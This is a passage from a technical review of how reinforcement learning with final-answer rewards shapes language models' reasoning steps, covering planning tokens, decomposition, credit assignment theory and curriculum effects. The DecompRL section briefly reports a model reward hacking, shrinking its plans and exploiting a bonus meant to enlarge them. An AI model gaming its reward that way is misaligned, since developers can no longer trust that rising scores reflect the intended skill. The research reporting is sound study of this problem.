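It is also unclear whether connections in the text match those inside the network. Bogdan and colleagues' second method hides one sentence from the model's attention and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. When Lee and colleagues used these measurements to predict their own arrows between steps, the results were barely better than linking each step to the ones just before it. That comparison doesn't test the resampling results, which concern the final answer.

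All of these figures depend on where the researchers cut the trace. Bogdan and colleagues use sentences because they consider a token too small to be a coherent step, while a paragraph may mix several. Lee and colleagues also split a sentence if its halves do different jobs, such as giving a value for x and then proposing a double-check. Several other schemes use whole paragraphs. With a coarser cut, a slip and its correction can fall into the same step, so the local check isn't counted. Annotators for *ReasoningFlow* agreed closely on the types of steps and arrows, with scores of 0.89 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they all worked from one author's segmentation, so their agreement doesn't show that people would cut a trace in the same places.

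### Execution first, then planning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, divided traces even more finely to track planning and execution separately during RL. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Tokens in the resulting stock phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", count as planning, and all others count as execution. The method needs no human annotator, but it misses plans expressed in unusual words and counts stock phrases as planning even when no real plan follows.

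Wang and colleagues tracked eight models, some of which also handle images. Early in training, the models typically became much more confident about execution tokens, and then their confidence levelled off. The variety of planning phrases kept growing for longer, rising steadily in the Qwen models but only later in Llama. Accuracy and trace length rose with this variety. They conclude that RL first makes execution reliable, because one slip in arithmetic can ruin a whole solution, and that planning then becomes the bottleneck.

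They also had GPT-4o sort the models' failed attempts by cause. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors in every model shown, which supports the claim about the bottleneck. The evidence for the first phase is weaker. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that better execution may not produce more right answers while the plan is still wrong. The first phase was also short or absent in stronger models, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which probably had little left to learn about execution.

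If planning is the bottleneck, it should help to concentrate training there. Wang and colleagues tested this with hierarchy-aware credit assignment (HICRA), a small change to GRPO. If A is a token's ordinary advantage, HICRA uses

A + 0.2 × |A| for planning tokens, and A for all others.

The version of GRPO that HICRA builds on subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the advantages are +0.75 for correct rollouts and −0.25 for wrong ones. HICRA changes these to +0.90 and −0.20 for planning tokens, so a plan gets more credit for success and less blame for failure. If a planning phrase appears once in each of the eight rollouts, its advantages add up to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = +0.60 under HICRA, but to zero under GRPO. HICRA thus encourages planning phrases in general, including those that appear equally often in correct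 and wrong rollouts.

HICRA, which puts extra weight on planning, worked better than plain GRPO in most comparisons. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 73.1% on the 2024 AIME with HICRA and 68.5% with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0% and 24.9%, respectively. Encouraging variety in all tokens, by contrast, left Qwen2.5-7B-Base's AIME score roughly the same as with GRPO and lowered its MATH-500 score from 77.6% to 57.4%. On the same model, however, an existing RL recipe called ORZ equalled HICRA on four of six tests and beat it on one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with HICRA than with GRPO on two of the six. Extra weight on planning seems to help, but how much varies with the model and the test.

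### Balanced and lopsided problems

Stock phrases show that a model is planning, but not how the parts of its solution fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target by arithmetic, using each of the given numbers once. Every solution can be drawn as a tree. With 3, 3, 8, 8 and the target 24, one solution is

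8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24.

Its tree has a division at the top. The left branch is the number 8, and the right branch is a subtraction, with the number 3 on its left and another division, 8 ÷ 3, on its right. Working from the bottom up, 8 ÷ 3 is 2⅔, 3 − 2⅔ is ⅓, and 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24. This tree is right-heavy, with one number on the left of the main operation and three on the right. The solution (9 × 5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 24 is left-heavy. A balanced solution, such as (9 − 3) × (7 − 3) = 24, has two numbers on each side. Its tree is also shallower, since neither subtraction depends on the other.

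Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. The reward was 0.9 for a correct expression plus 0.1 for correct formatting. The table shows what share of the final answers of each shape were correct on new four-number puzzles. It covers only subtraction and division because the order of the branches doesn't change a sum or a product.

| Main operation and shape | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 3 billion (%) | 7 billion (%) |
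|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, balanced | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73 | 76 | 86 |
| Division, balanced | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Division, left-heavy | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Division, right-heavy | 61 | 76 | 80 |

The models also learned balanced solutions earlier, and balanced solutions were the most reliable at every model size. The smallest model did badly on right-heavy trees. In the two larger models, the gap between right-heavy and left-heavy trees was small, and for subtraction the largest model did better on right-heavy trees.

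Rarity in the training data can't explain the pattern, because Park and colleagues made every form of solution about equally common. They chose the form first and then found numbers to fit it. The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles produces far more simple sums than awkward divisions, since 120 random trees reduce to A + B + C + D and only one gives A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). Park and colleagues attribute the trouble with right-heavy trees to a "lookahead bottleneck", meaning that a model writing from left to right has to commit to "8 ÷" before it has written the complicated part that makes the choice worthwhile. SFT on the same task did not produce this order of difficulty, which suggests that the order comes from RL and not from the puzzles. However, a model could work out the bracket earlier in its trace, so the difficulty may lie in finding the expression as much as in writing it down.

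The models did recombine parts in new ways. In one run, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the form, first with three numbers and then within four-number solutions. Before RL, the model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for puzzles that needed them. The trained models also solved many longer puzzles, finding a correct answer within 32 attempts to 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number ones.

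There is some evidence of the same preference in formal mathematics. Park and colleagues examined proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean, at points where a proof splits into exactly two subtasks. In the model's SFT examples, 51% of proofs were balanced and 35% right-heavy. After RL, the model's own proofs of the same statements were 56% balanced and 29% right-heavy. The researchers didn't have the version of the model from between SFT and RL, so they can't be sure RL caused the whole change.

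### Sending the parts to separate calls

The two halves of a balanced tree don't depend on each other, so separate calls of a model could work on them at the same time. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programming contests. One copy of a model writes a plan of up to six Python functions, with a name, inputs and a description for each, but no code. A second copy then writes several versions of each function, given the plan but not the code of the other functions. An ordinary program assembles the versions in different combinations and tests them.

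With n functions and k versions of each, nk + 1 calls yield up to kⁿ complete programs. Three functions with eight versions each take 25 calls and give 512 programs, while six functions take 49 calls and give 262,144. Generating 512 candidates this way takes about 4,000 tokens, while writing each program whole takes 198,000. Running the tests then takes the most time, so without parallel machines, the total time per problem in training falls only from about 14,000 seconds to 11,900.

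The reward still comes only from the tests. Decugis and colleagues calculate the credit for one version of a function by taking an overall score for all the tested combinations and subtracting the score for the combinations without that version. The score lies between the average and the best reward, so a plan can earn credit even if only a few of its combinations work. They train the planning copy first, then the coding copy. Training both together made the output lose its variety.

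On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, DecompRL outperformed GRPO only with a large token budget. With 5,000 tokens per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 18% of the problems with DecompRL and 29% with GRPO. DecompRL led by 40% to 38% at 50,000 tokens and by 48% to 44% at 500,000. It did worse than the untrained model on easy problems, where a single complete program is usually enough. The plans also shrank to fewer functions during training, so the model was dividing problems less. Decugis and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking. When they tried a bonus for larger plans, the model exploited that too. Rewarding a model for passing tests does not seem to be enough to make it divide problems.

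Very long inputs give a stronger reason to divide, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and its answers often get worse well before that limit. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that inspects the text, cuts it up and sends the pieces to other model calls, often in a loop. The code stores the results in more variables and can count, sort or join them. To count the questions of a certain type in a long list, for example, the code can use a separate call to label each batch and then add up the labels itself.

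On OOLONG, a test that requires a judgement about nearly every line of a long text, GPT-5 scored 44% alone and 56% with this system, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces. A harder version requires comparing pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length. On that version, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.1% alone, 58% with the system, and 76% when the calls could divide their own pieces again, down to three levels. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, extra levels lowered the OOLONG score from 48% to 26% with two levels and 32% with three. That model made many syntax errors in its code, and more levels meant more places for them to occur.

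Scores depended heavily on how the problems were divided. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent subproblems, the recursive system raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. Evidently, the model could solve many of the parts but often failed to divide the problem well without help.

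### Learning how to divide

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, asked whether training could supply that missing skill. A harness is the software around a model that controls the input to each model call. If the main model divides an unfamiliar task into familiar kinds of pieces, each call handles only familiar input, even though the whole task is new. They call such a task "locally in-distribution".

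The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on short tasks, updating it only on the text of the main call, and then tested it on tasks between 2 and 64 times as long. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks rose along with scores on the short ones. The same model without a harness often did well on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. A learned strategy could also carry over to a new subject. For instance, practice in classifying questions by topic helped the model check a long list for spam.

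This worked when the new task had to be divided in the same way as the old one. On eight harder benchmarks that needed other strategies, RL on the short tasks raised the harness's average score from 15.3% to 22.3%. The untrained model scored 22.6% without a harness, so the trained model with one did no better. Training also reduced how often the model divided problems, with the share of runs that included at least one separate call falling from 49.5% to 35.8%. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained only 2.4 points from the same training.

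Zhang and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 devise a strategy for each benchmark and build artificial tasks that the same strategy would solve. They used SFT to train Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 traces of the main call following these strategies, plus a smaller number from the separate calls. Its average score rose from 46.1% to 58.5%, and the share of its runs that used separate calls rose from 43% to 97%. With RL on the artificial tasks and no strategy supplied, the average reached 52.9%. Outcome rewards taught the model something about how to divide problems, but it learned more from examples of good divisions.

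At least one large developer trains its main model with RL to manage others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the most openly documented industrial case it found. K2.5's main agent could direct up to 100 sub-agents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a limit of 300 for the later K2.6 and names the training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). According to Prompting Guide, a tutorial site, PARL rewards the main agent for starting sub-agents, for getting their tasks finished, and for the quality of the overall result. The sub-agents aren't trained, partly because a correct final answer doesn't mean that each of them did well.

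PARL counts critical steps, meaning the steps in the longest chain that must happen one after another. If the main agent takes 5 steps and then three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps side by side, the count is 35, not 57. Adding sub-agents lowers the count only if it shortens the longest chain. Moonshot reports that using sub-agents instead of a single agent cuts the critical steps in large searches by a factor of 3 to 4.5. It has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, so it is hard to say how much of that reduction comes from RL.

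Running more sub-agents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage sub-agents, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended more on whether the main agent divided the work so that sub-agents did not repeat one another's tasks or wait for one another's results.

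## How can a reward for the final answer alone teach the right steps?

An outcome reward can teach the right steps because training draws on many rollouts. A step that makes success more likely appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, and over many updates this difference raises the step's probability. The reward for a single rollout doesn't distinguish helpful steps from unhelpful ones, since all the rollout's tokens get the same advantage.

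Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out what this means for GRPO. They add up the advantages of all the rollouts in a group that contain a given step. Leaving aside clipping and the divergence term, the total has the same sign as

(share of correct rollouts with the step) − (share of wrong rollouts with the step).

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, two were correct and six were wrong. If a step appears in both correct rollouts and three of the wrong ones, the difference is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the update makes the step more likely. If a false simplification appears in one correct rollout and four wrong ones, the difference is 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17, so the update makes it less likely, even though one rollout that contained it earned the full reward.

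GRPO therefore roughly assigns credit to steps by comparing rollouts. How well this works depends on how strongly each step correlates with success, which varies with the problem and the model.

### A chain with a check only at the end

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses this question in a simplified setting. Each chain of reasoning has a fixed number of steps, S. At each step, the model picks one operation from a fixed list, which determines the next token from the text so far. For example, in long addition, an operation might add two digits and a carry. The model can already carry out every operation, and training changes only how likely it is to pick each one at each step.

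The correct chain is the one sequence of operations that gives an accepted answer on every prompt. Wrong chains may also pass on some prompts, and because the verifier checks only the final answer, it can't distinguish them from the correct chain when they do.

Each operation has its own adjustable score, or logit, at each step number, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training can therefore change the scores for step 3 without changing those for step 4. The scores don't depend on the text, so the model has the same probability of picking a given operation at step 3 whatever the prompt and whatever it has already written.

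Barzilai and colleagues train the model with a rule similar to REINFORCE, one of the oldest RL algorithms. The model generates chains until the verifier has accepted enough to fill a batch. They discard the rejected chains and update the model to make every choice in the accepted ones more likely, without clipping or a divergence term.

### The task-advantage ratio

Let A be the event that the model picks a certain operation at a certain step. Its task-advantage ratio is

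ρ = P(success | A) / P(success | not A).

Both probabilities are averages over the prompts and over whatever the model does at its other steps. The ratio therefore depends on the current model as well as the problem, so it can change during training.

Barzilai and colleagues proved that the average change in the operation's score after one update is exactly

η γ² × P(A | success) × (1 − P(A)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

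Here η is the learning rate and γ is a constant that sets how strongly scores affect the output. Together they set only the scale of the update, while the last factor sets its direction. That factor is positive when ρ is above 1, zero at 1, and negative below 1, so training reinforces a step only if taking it raises the chance of final success. The factor P(A | success) is small for an operation that rarely appears in accepted chains, so training has few examples of it to learn from. The factor 1 − P(A) shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain to pick the operation, since the probability of picking it can't rise any further.

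The formula comes from a simple count. An accepted chain that contains A pushes the score up by 1 − P(A), and one that doesn't contain it pushes the score down by P(A), both in units of ηγ². The average push is

P(A | success) − P(A),

so an operation gains if it is more common in accepted chains than in the model's attempts as a whole. Bayes' rule turns this difference into the longer formula. Suppose the model picks A half the time and ρ is 2. Accepted chains with A are then twice as common as accepted chains without it, so P(A | success) is 2/3 and the average push is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The longer formula gives the same result, 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2.

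The difference can also be written as

P(A) × [P(success | A) − P(success)] / P(success).

RL researchers usually call the quantity in brackets the advantage of a step. It is how far the step raises the chance of success above the model's average, and it always has the same sign as 1 − 1/ρ.

### Mistakes the model can recover from

In the favourable case, each wrong step lowers the chance of success by a constant factor. If the model recovers from a wrong step with probability λ, a chain with three wrong steps succeeds with probability λ³. The other steps affect the numerator and denominator of the ratio equally, so they cancel, and the ratio for the correct operation is 1/λ. If the model recovers from half its wrong steps, the ratio is 2.

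Suppose such a model picks the correct operation half the time at every step. Each step then multiplies the chance of success by 0.75 on average. In a chain of four steps, the chance of success is 0.75³ ≈ 42% if a given step is right and 21% if it is wrong. With 20 steps, the figures are about 0.42% and 0.21%. Success becomes rare in longer chains, but getting a given step right still doubles the chance of it.

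Barzilai and colleagues proved that training finds the correct chain if this kind of advantage holds throughout. At every step, the correct operation must have a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive α, and every other operation must have a ratio below 1. This must also hold for any model that is at least as likely as the starting model to pick each correct operation. The number of updates needed for a success rate of 1 − ε is then at most

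C × (1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²,

where C is a constant and m is the smallest of ε, 1/2 and the starting probabilities of the correct operations. A chain twice as long needs slightly more than four times as many updates. The square appears because one bad step can ruin a chain, so the error at each step has to fall to about ε/S. The proof makes the learning rate proportional to this target, and the pushes themselves get smaller as the error approaches it. In simulations, the number of updates also grew with the square of the length.

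The bound describes how training time grows but doesn't predict actual training times. With the constants in the proof, ten steps, a ratio of 2 and m = 0.1 give nearly nine million updates, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 training steps.

The estimate that training grows with the square of the chain's length also leaves out the largest use of compute, because it counts updates and not rollouts. Each batch contains only successes, however many failed attempts the model generated to get them. In the example with λ = 1/2, a model that starts with a 50% chance of being right at each step needs about 315 attempts per success on a 20-step chain and about 1.8 million on a 50-step chain. If it starts at 95% per step, it needs only three or four attempts on the 50-step chain. The estimate is therefore realistic only for a model that already succeeds fairly often. *Save the Good Prefix*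 (2026) derives a lower bound for a model that starts by choosing at random in a setting where only the correct path earns a reward. Such a model learns nothing until it happens to sample the whole path.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, found a similar limit in a different model, a one-layer transformer that has to apply a list of transformations in order, much as in the ball-swapping problem. It can already apply each transformation but has to learn which one comes next. They assume that applying the transformations in the wrong order almost never gives the right result, so a correct answer is strong evidence of correct steps. Even so, they proved that outcome rewards teach only short chains when training starts from a nearly random policy. Beyond a critical length, the gradient, which determines how training changes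 the parameters, is exponentially small at the start. SFT on the intermediate results teaches chains beyond this length, and RL can too if the training problems range from easy to hard. Together, the two theories suggest that a high ratio is not enough, because it sets the direction of learning while the success rate determines how much computation each useful update takes.

### Parities

The parity task, whose answer depends on a hidden set of bits, is the unfavourable case. Wies and colleagues showed that a model can learn it when training supplies the intermediate results. Barzilai and colleagues studied training with only a reward for the final answer.

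Each bit is +1 or −1, so the answer is the product of the hidden bits. The model goes through the d bits in order and either multiplies each one into a running product or skips it. As in the version that Wies and colleagues studied, a single wrong choice makes the answer no more accurate than a coin toss, so a chain with one mistake is right no more often than a chain with ten.

Now let the model start by choosing at random. If it makes the right choice at one particular bit, the other d − 1 choices are all right with probability 1/2^(d−1), and the answer is then certain to be correct. Otherwise the answer is correct half the time. Hence

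P(success | right choice) = ½ × (1 + 1/2^(d−1)),

P(success | wrong choice) = ½,

and the ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1). With 10 bits it exceeds 1 by 1/512, or about 0.002. The right choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.1%, and it would take on the order of a million rollouts to detect such a small difference reliably. With 32 bits, the ratio exceeds 1 by about half a billionth.

Parities still technically satisfy the theorem's condition, since the correct choice has a small advantage at every step. Training would eventually find the hidden set, but the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. Correct final answers are common here, unlike in a long chain of recoverable steps, but they reveal almost nothing about which steps were right.

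The difficulty is greatest at the start. If the model makes the right choice at each of the other d − 1 bits with probability q, the ratio is 1 + q^(d−1). For 10 bits and q = 0.9, that is 1.39, which is large enough to learn from. Examples of worked solutions can bring a model to this point. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves that a model pretrained on a mixture of long and short parity demonstrations fails to learn the task in pretraining but succeeds after RL that rewards a correct chain of thought. The demonstrations can go through the bits in different orders. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parities from traces in k different orders, and the data and training time they needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

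Barzilai and colleagues think exponential cases like this are unlikely in ordinary use of language models, because each wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely. That seems reasonable for problems with long numerical answers, but yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions are closer to parities, since wrong steps often lead to the right answer by luck.

### When the starting model decides the result

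In the third case, training can settle on the wrong steps permanently. The prompt is the number 1 or 2, with equal probability. The model takes two steps, and at each step it writes either 1 or 2. The verifier accepts three sequences, each consisting of the prompt and the two steps:

(1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2).

Writing 1 twice always passes, so 1 is the correct choice at both steps. Writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt is 1.

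Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, it succeeds when it also writes 1 at the other, which has probability p. If it writes 2 at one step, it succeeds when it writes 2 at the other and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for the correct choice is therefore

ρ = p / [(1 − p)/2] = 2p / (1 − p).

This ratio is above 1 when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. If p starts above 1/3, each update raises it, which raises the ratio, and the model ends up writing 1 every time. If p starts below 1/3, each update lowers it, which lowers the ratio, until the model always writes 2 and passes the check on half the prompts. The proof assumes very large batches, so that chance variation can't carry the model across the threshold.

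The overall success rate is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which gives these results for four starting points:

| Starting probability of the correct step | Ratio at the start | Success rate at the start | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 36% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 33.5% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 34% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 37.5% | 100% |

A model that starts at 0.2 has a higher success rate than one that starts at 0.4, but only the model that starts at 0.4 learns the right steps. The reward rises during training in all four cases, so an early rise is not a sign that the model is learning the right steps.

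The threshold of 1/3 depends on how training collects its successes. Barzilai and colleagues describe an algorithm in which the model retries each prompt until it succeeds, but their proof pools the successes from both prompts. With pooling, a model that mostly writes 2 gets most of its successes from prompt 1, where writing 2 works. If the model retried each prompt until it succeeded, half the successes would come from prompt 2, where only writing 1 works, and the correct step would become more likely from any starting point. Repeating the calculation with GRPO's advantages and very large groups gives a threshold of 1/4, so the trap still exists under GRPO but is smaller.

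The trap also depends on the model being unable to adapt its choice to the prompt. A model that could adapt would learn to write 1 on prompt 2, since only 1 ever works there. Real models do read the prompt, but they use the same parameters across problems, so a habit that earns rewards on some problems can still spread to others where it fails.

### What the simplified model leaves out

Barzilai and colleagues assume in their theory that the skills are fixed. They base this on evidence that RL mostly selects and sharpens what a model learned in pretraining, but researchers still dispute how far that is true. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that a small transformer trained with RL learned to combine several operations into one step, something that never appeared in its pretraining data.

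The length is also fixed, whereas reasoning models can add steps to check and repair their work. As a model gets better at repairing mistakes, λ rises and the ratio 1/λ falls. If it recovers from 90% of its wrong steps, the ratio is only 1.11, so an outcome reward does little to train it to avoid those mistakes. This may partly explain why long traces contain so many wrong steps unconnected to the final answer, as Lee and colleagues found, although nobody has tested this explanation.

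Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the effect of a further simplification, training on successes alone. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as one that allows "dff" to be replaced with "l". In the later training, the model had to reduce a string to a given letter. It earned a reward of 1 if its steps followed on from one another and ended in the right letter, even if some rewrites broke the rules. A program could check every rewrite afterwards.

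In one experiment, researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the successful rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. Both methods used the same kinds of problems and four rollouts per problem. The model trained by rejection fine-tuning made many invalid rewrites throughout training. Under GRPO, invalid rewrites stayed rare, and valid shortcuts became more common.

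Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, training only on successes changes the model in the same direction as training on the reward, so rejection fine-tuning and GRPO should agree in principle. With only a few rollouts per problem, however, a successful trace may contain an invalid step by chance, and rejection fine-tuning teaches the model that step along with the useful ones. GRPO can make the step less likely if it is common in the failed traces. Training only on successes is therefore a fair approximation in a theory about averages, but a worse one for small groups of rollouts.

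### Comparison with real models

The most direct evidence that outcome rewards can teach valid steps to a pretrained language model is another experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. They first used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, within a limit of 128 tokens. On 200 new circuits, every trace that reached a correct final answer contained only valid steps. An invalid step probably makes a correct answer much less likely in this task, and the theory predicts success when that is true.

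Evidence also suggests that training mostly shifts probability between options the model already has. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. They showed almost no change at more than 83% of token positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. Where they did change, probability mainly moved between tokens that were already plausible. Replacing a small share of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse replacement removed it. SFT changed many more positions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same sparse pattern for three algorithms, GRPO, PPO and RLOO.

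The update formula would produce this pattern if most tokens either made no difference to success or were already almost certain. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that updates concentrate on low-probability tokens, which fits the factor 1 − P(A). But other accounts of RL could also explain these results, since none of the three papers measured how individual steps affect success. The fit is also imperfect, because one of the recipes in *Sparse but Critical* overturned some choices to which the original model had given high probability.

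Evidence also supports the prediction that the starting model matters, though the 1/3 threshold is untested outside the toy problem. In the letter-rewriting task, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often several reductions appeared in a row in the pretraining data. Models pretrained on more of these sequences later developed more valid shortcuts under RL. A model pretrained on about as many reductions, but scattered among other steps, did much worse. The benefit depended on whether the pretraining data presented the operations as parts of a longer procedure.

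Barzilai and colleagues leave measuring the task-advantage ratio in real models as an open problem. The closest work is *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), in which Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the ordinary advantage of steps in mathematical solutions by Qwen3 models. They split each solution into paragraphs, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and recorded the share of these attempts that reached the same final answer as the original solution. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points.

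Only about 2% of steps met that standard in Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, and even fewer did with it on. In one geometry problem, the model's chance of reaching the correct answer rose from 52% to 94% after a step where it looked for an error in a point's coordinates. An earlier step, where it suspected an error in the problem's setup, had no effect. Consequential steps were more common on harder sets of problems, and nearly all solutions to AIME problems contained at least one.

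These measurements can't be converted directly into ratios, because the 52% is an average over everything the model might have written next, including the helpful step. The ratio requires the success rate when the model does not take that step. If the model had a 10% chance of taking the step, the success rate without it would be about 47% and the ratio about 2. If the chance were 50%, the success rate without the step would be 10% and the ratio 9.4.

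A step can also have a low advantage even though it is necessary. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model evaluating a logical expression is certain to work out one part of it correctly. That step has an advantage of zero, although the model might fail without it. In the update formula, the factor 1 − P(A) is likewise zero for a step the model always takes, so outcome rewards stop strengthening it. Measuring the step's ratio would require rollouts that skip it, which the model never produces on its own.

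Bogdan and colleagues came close to the right comparison when they resampled solutions and discarded continuations that began with a sentence similar in meaning to the original. They measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. Dividing the success rate with the original sentence by the success rate without it would have given a ratio for that point in that trace. Du and colleagues note that the method becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because few different continuations remain. The ratio in the theorem is an average over many prompts and changes as the model learns, so testing the theory would require repeating the resampling on many problems at several stages of training.

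## Which practice problems make the reward informative?

Since GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail, a practice problem is useful only when the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight rollouts include both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
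|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a developer would need about 840 rollouts, instead of eight, for a 57% chance of at least one success.

Suppose such a problem has three parts, and the model solves each part 10% of the time. It still solves the whole problem only once in 1,000 tries, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if a verifier checks each part separately, each part has a 57% chance of producing a mixed group.

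This assumes that the model can attempt each part without solving the previous one. If it must solve them in order, it reaches and solves the second part only 1% of the time, so only 7.7% of groups are mixed on that part. The model then learns the first part before the second. Once it solves the first part 90% of the time, it gets the second part right in 9% of rollouts, and 53% of groups are mixed on the second part.

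### When no attempt succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when a model never succeeds at the start. In their puzzle, the model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped network, where several branches run out from a central node, and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it.

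Ordinary RL made no progress, as expected, and neither did three methods that should cope better with rare rewards. The first, VinePPO, generates extra rollouts from just before and just after each step and scores the step by the change in the success rate. When every rollout fails, both rates are zero, so the score is too. The second, which rewards progress, estimates these success rates with a different model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. These gave non-zero scores to at least half of the steps, but the model in training still solved no puzzles and often produced repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model they were scoring. The third, which rewards getting at least one right answer in several attempts, was unstable. All four methods succeeded on puzzles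 with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

The model learned to solve the hard puzzles when easier ones with five branches of five nodes made up half the training set, with no change to the RL algorithm. Two other kinds of easy puzzle did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved only the easy half of the training set, and the reward levelled off at about 0.5.

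A mixture of all four kinds of puzzle also worked, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which easy problems will work. But this evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether it extends to mathematics or programming.

For programming, a developer can also get a signal from the hard problem itself by rewarding the model for the share of tests its program passes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) did this on a family of coding tasks that the model had never solved. Partial credit soon stopped helping, and the model still passed every test less than 1% of the time. The researchers then rewarded the model only for passing every test, and after further training it suddenly found the strategy for solving the whole family. Partial credit had made full successes just common enough to learn from. Partial credit is possible only where the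 tests can detect that a program is partly right.

### Following a chain

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically how much easy problems can matter. The task has two separate chains of n nodes. The model receives all the links in any order, plus a starting node, and must name the last node of the starting node's chain. It writes one node at a time and stops when it writes the last node of either chain. The reward is 1 if it stops at the correct one. This task contains the ball-swapping problem, so a single pass is probably not enough for long chains.

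Rewards are common here, because a model that wanders at random stops at the correct end half the time. As with parities, the trouble is that they contain little information. Suppose the model follows the next link with probability 0.8 and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts k links from the end, its chance of a correct answer is

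0.8ᵏ + ½ × (1 − 0.8ᵏ).

The model's success rate is 90% one link from the end, 50.6% from 20 links away, and less than a thousandth of a percentage point above 50% from 50 links away. If the model improves and follows each link with probability 0.9, its success rate rises to 95% from one link away but only to 50.3% from 50 links away. The improvement is therefore much easier to detect on the short problem.

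Ran-Milo and colleagues proved two theorems about a one-layer transformer trained on this task:

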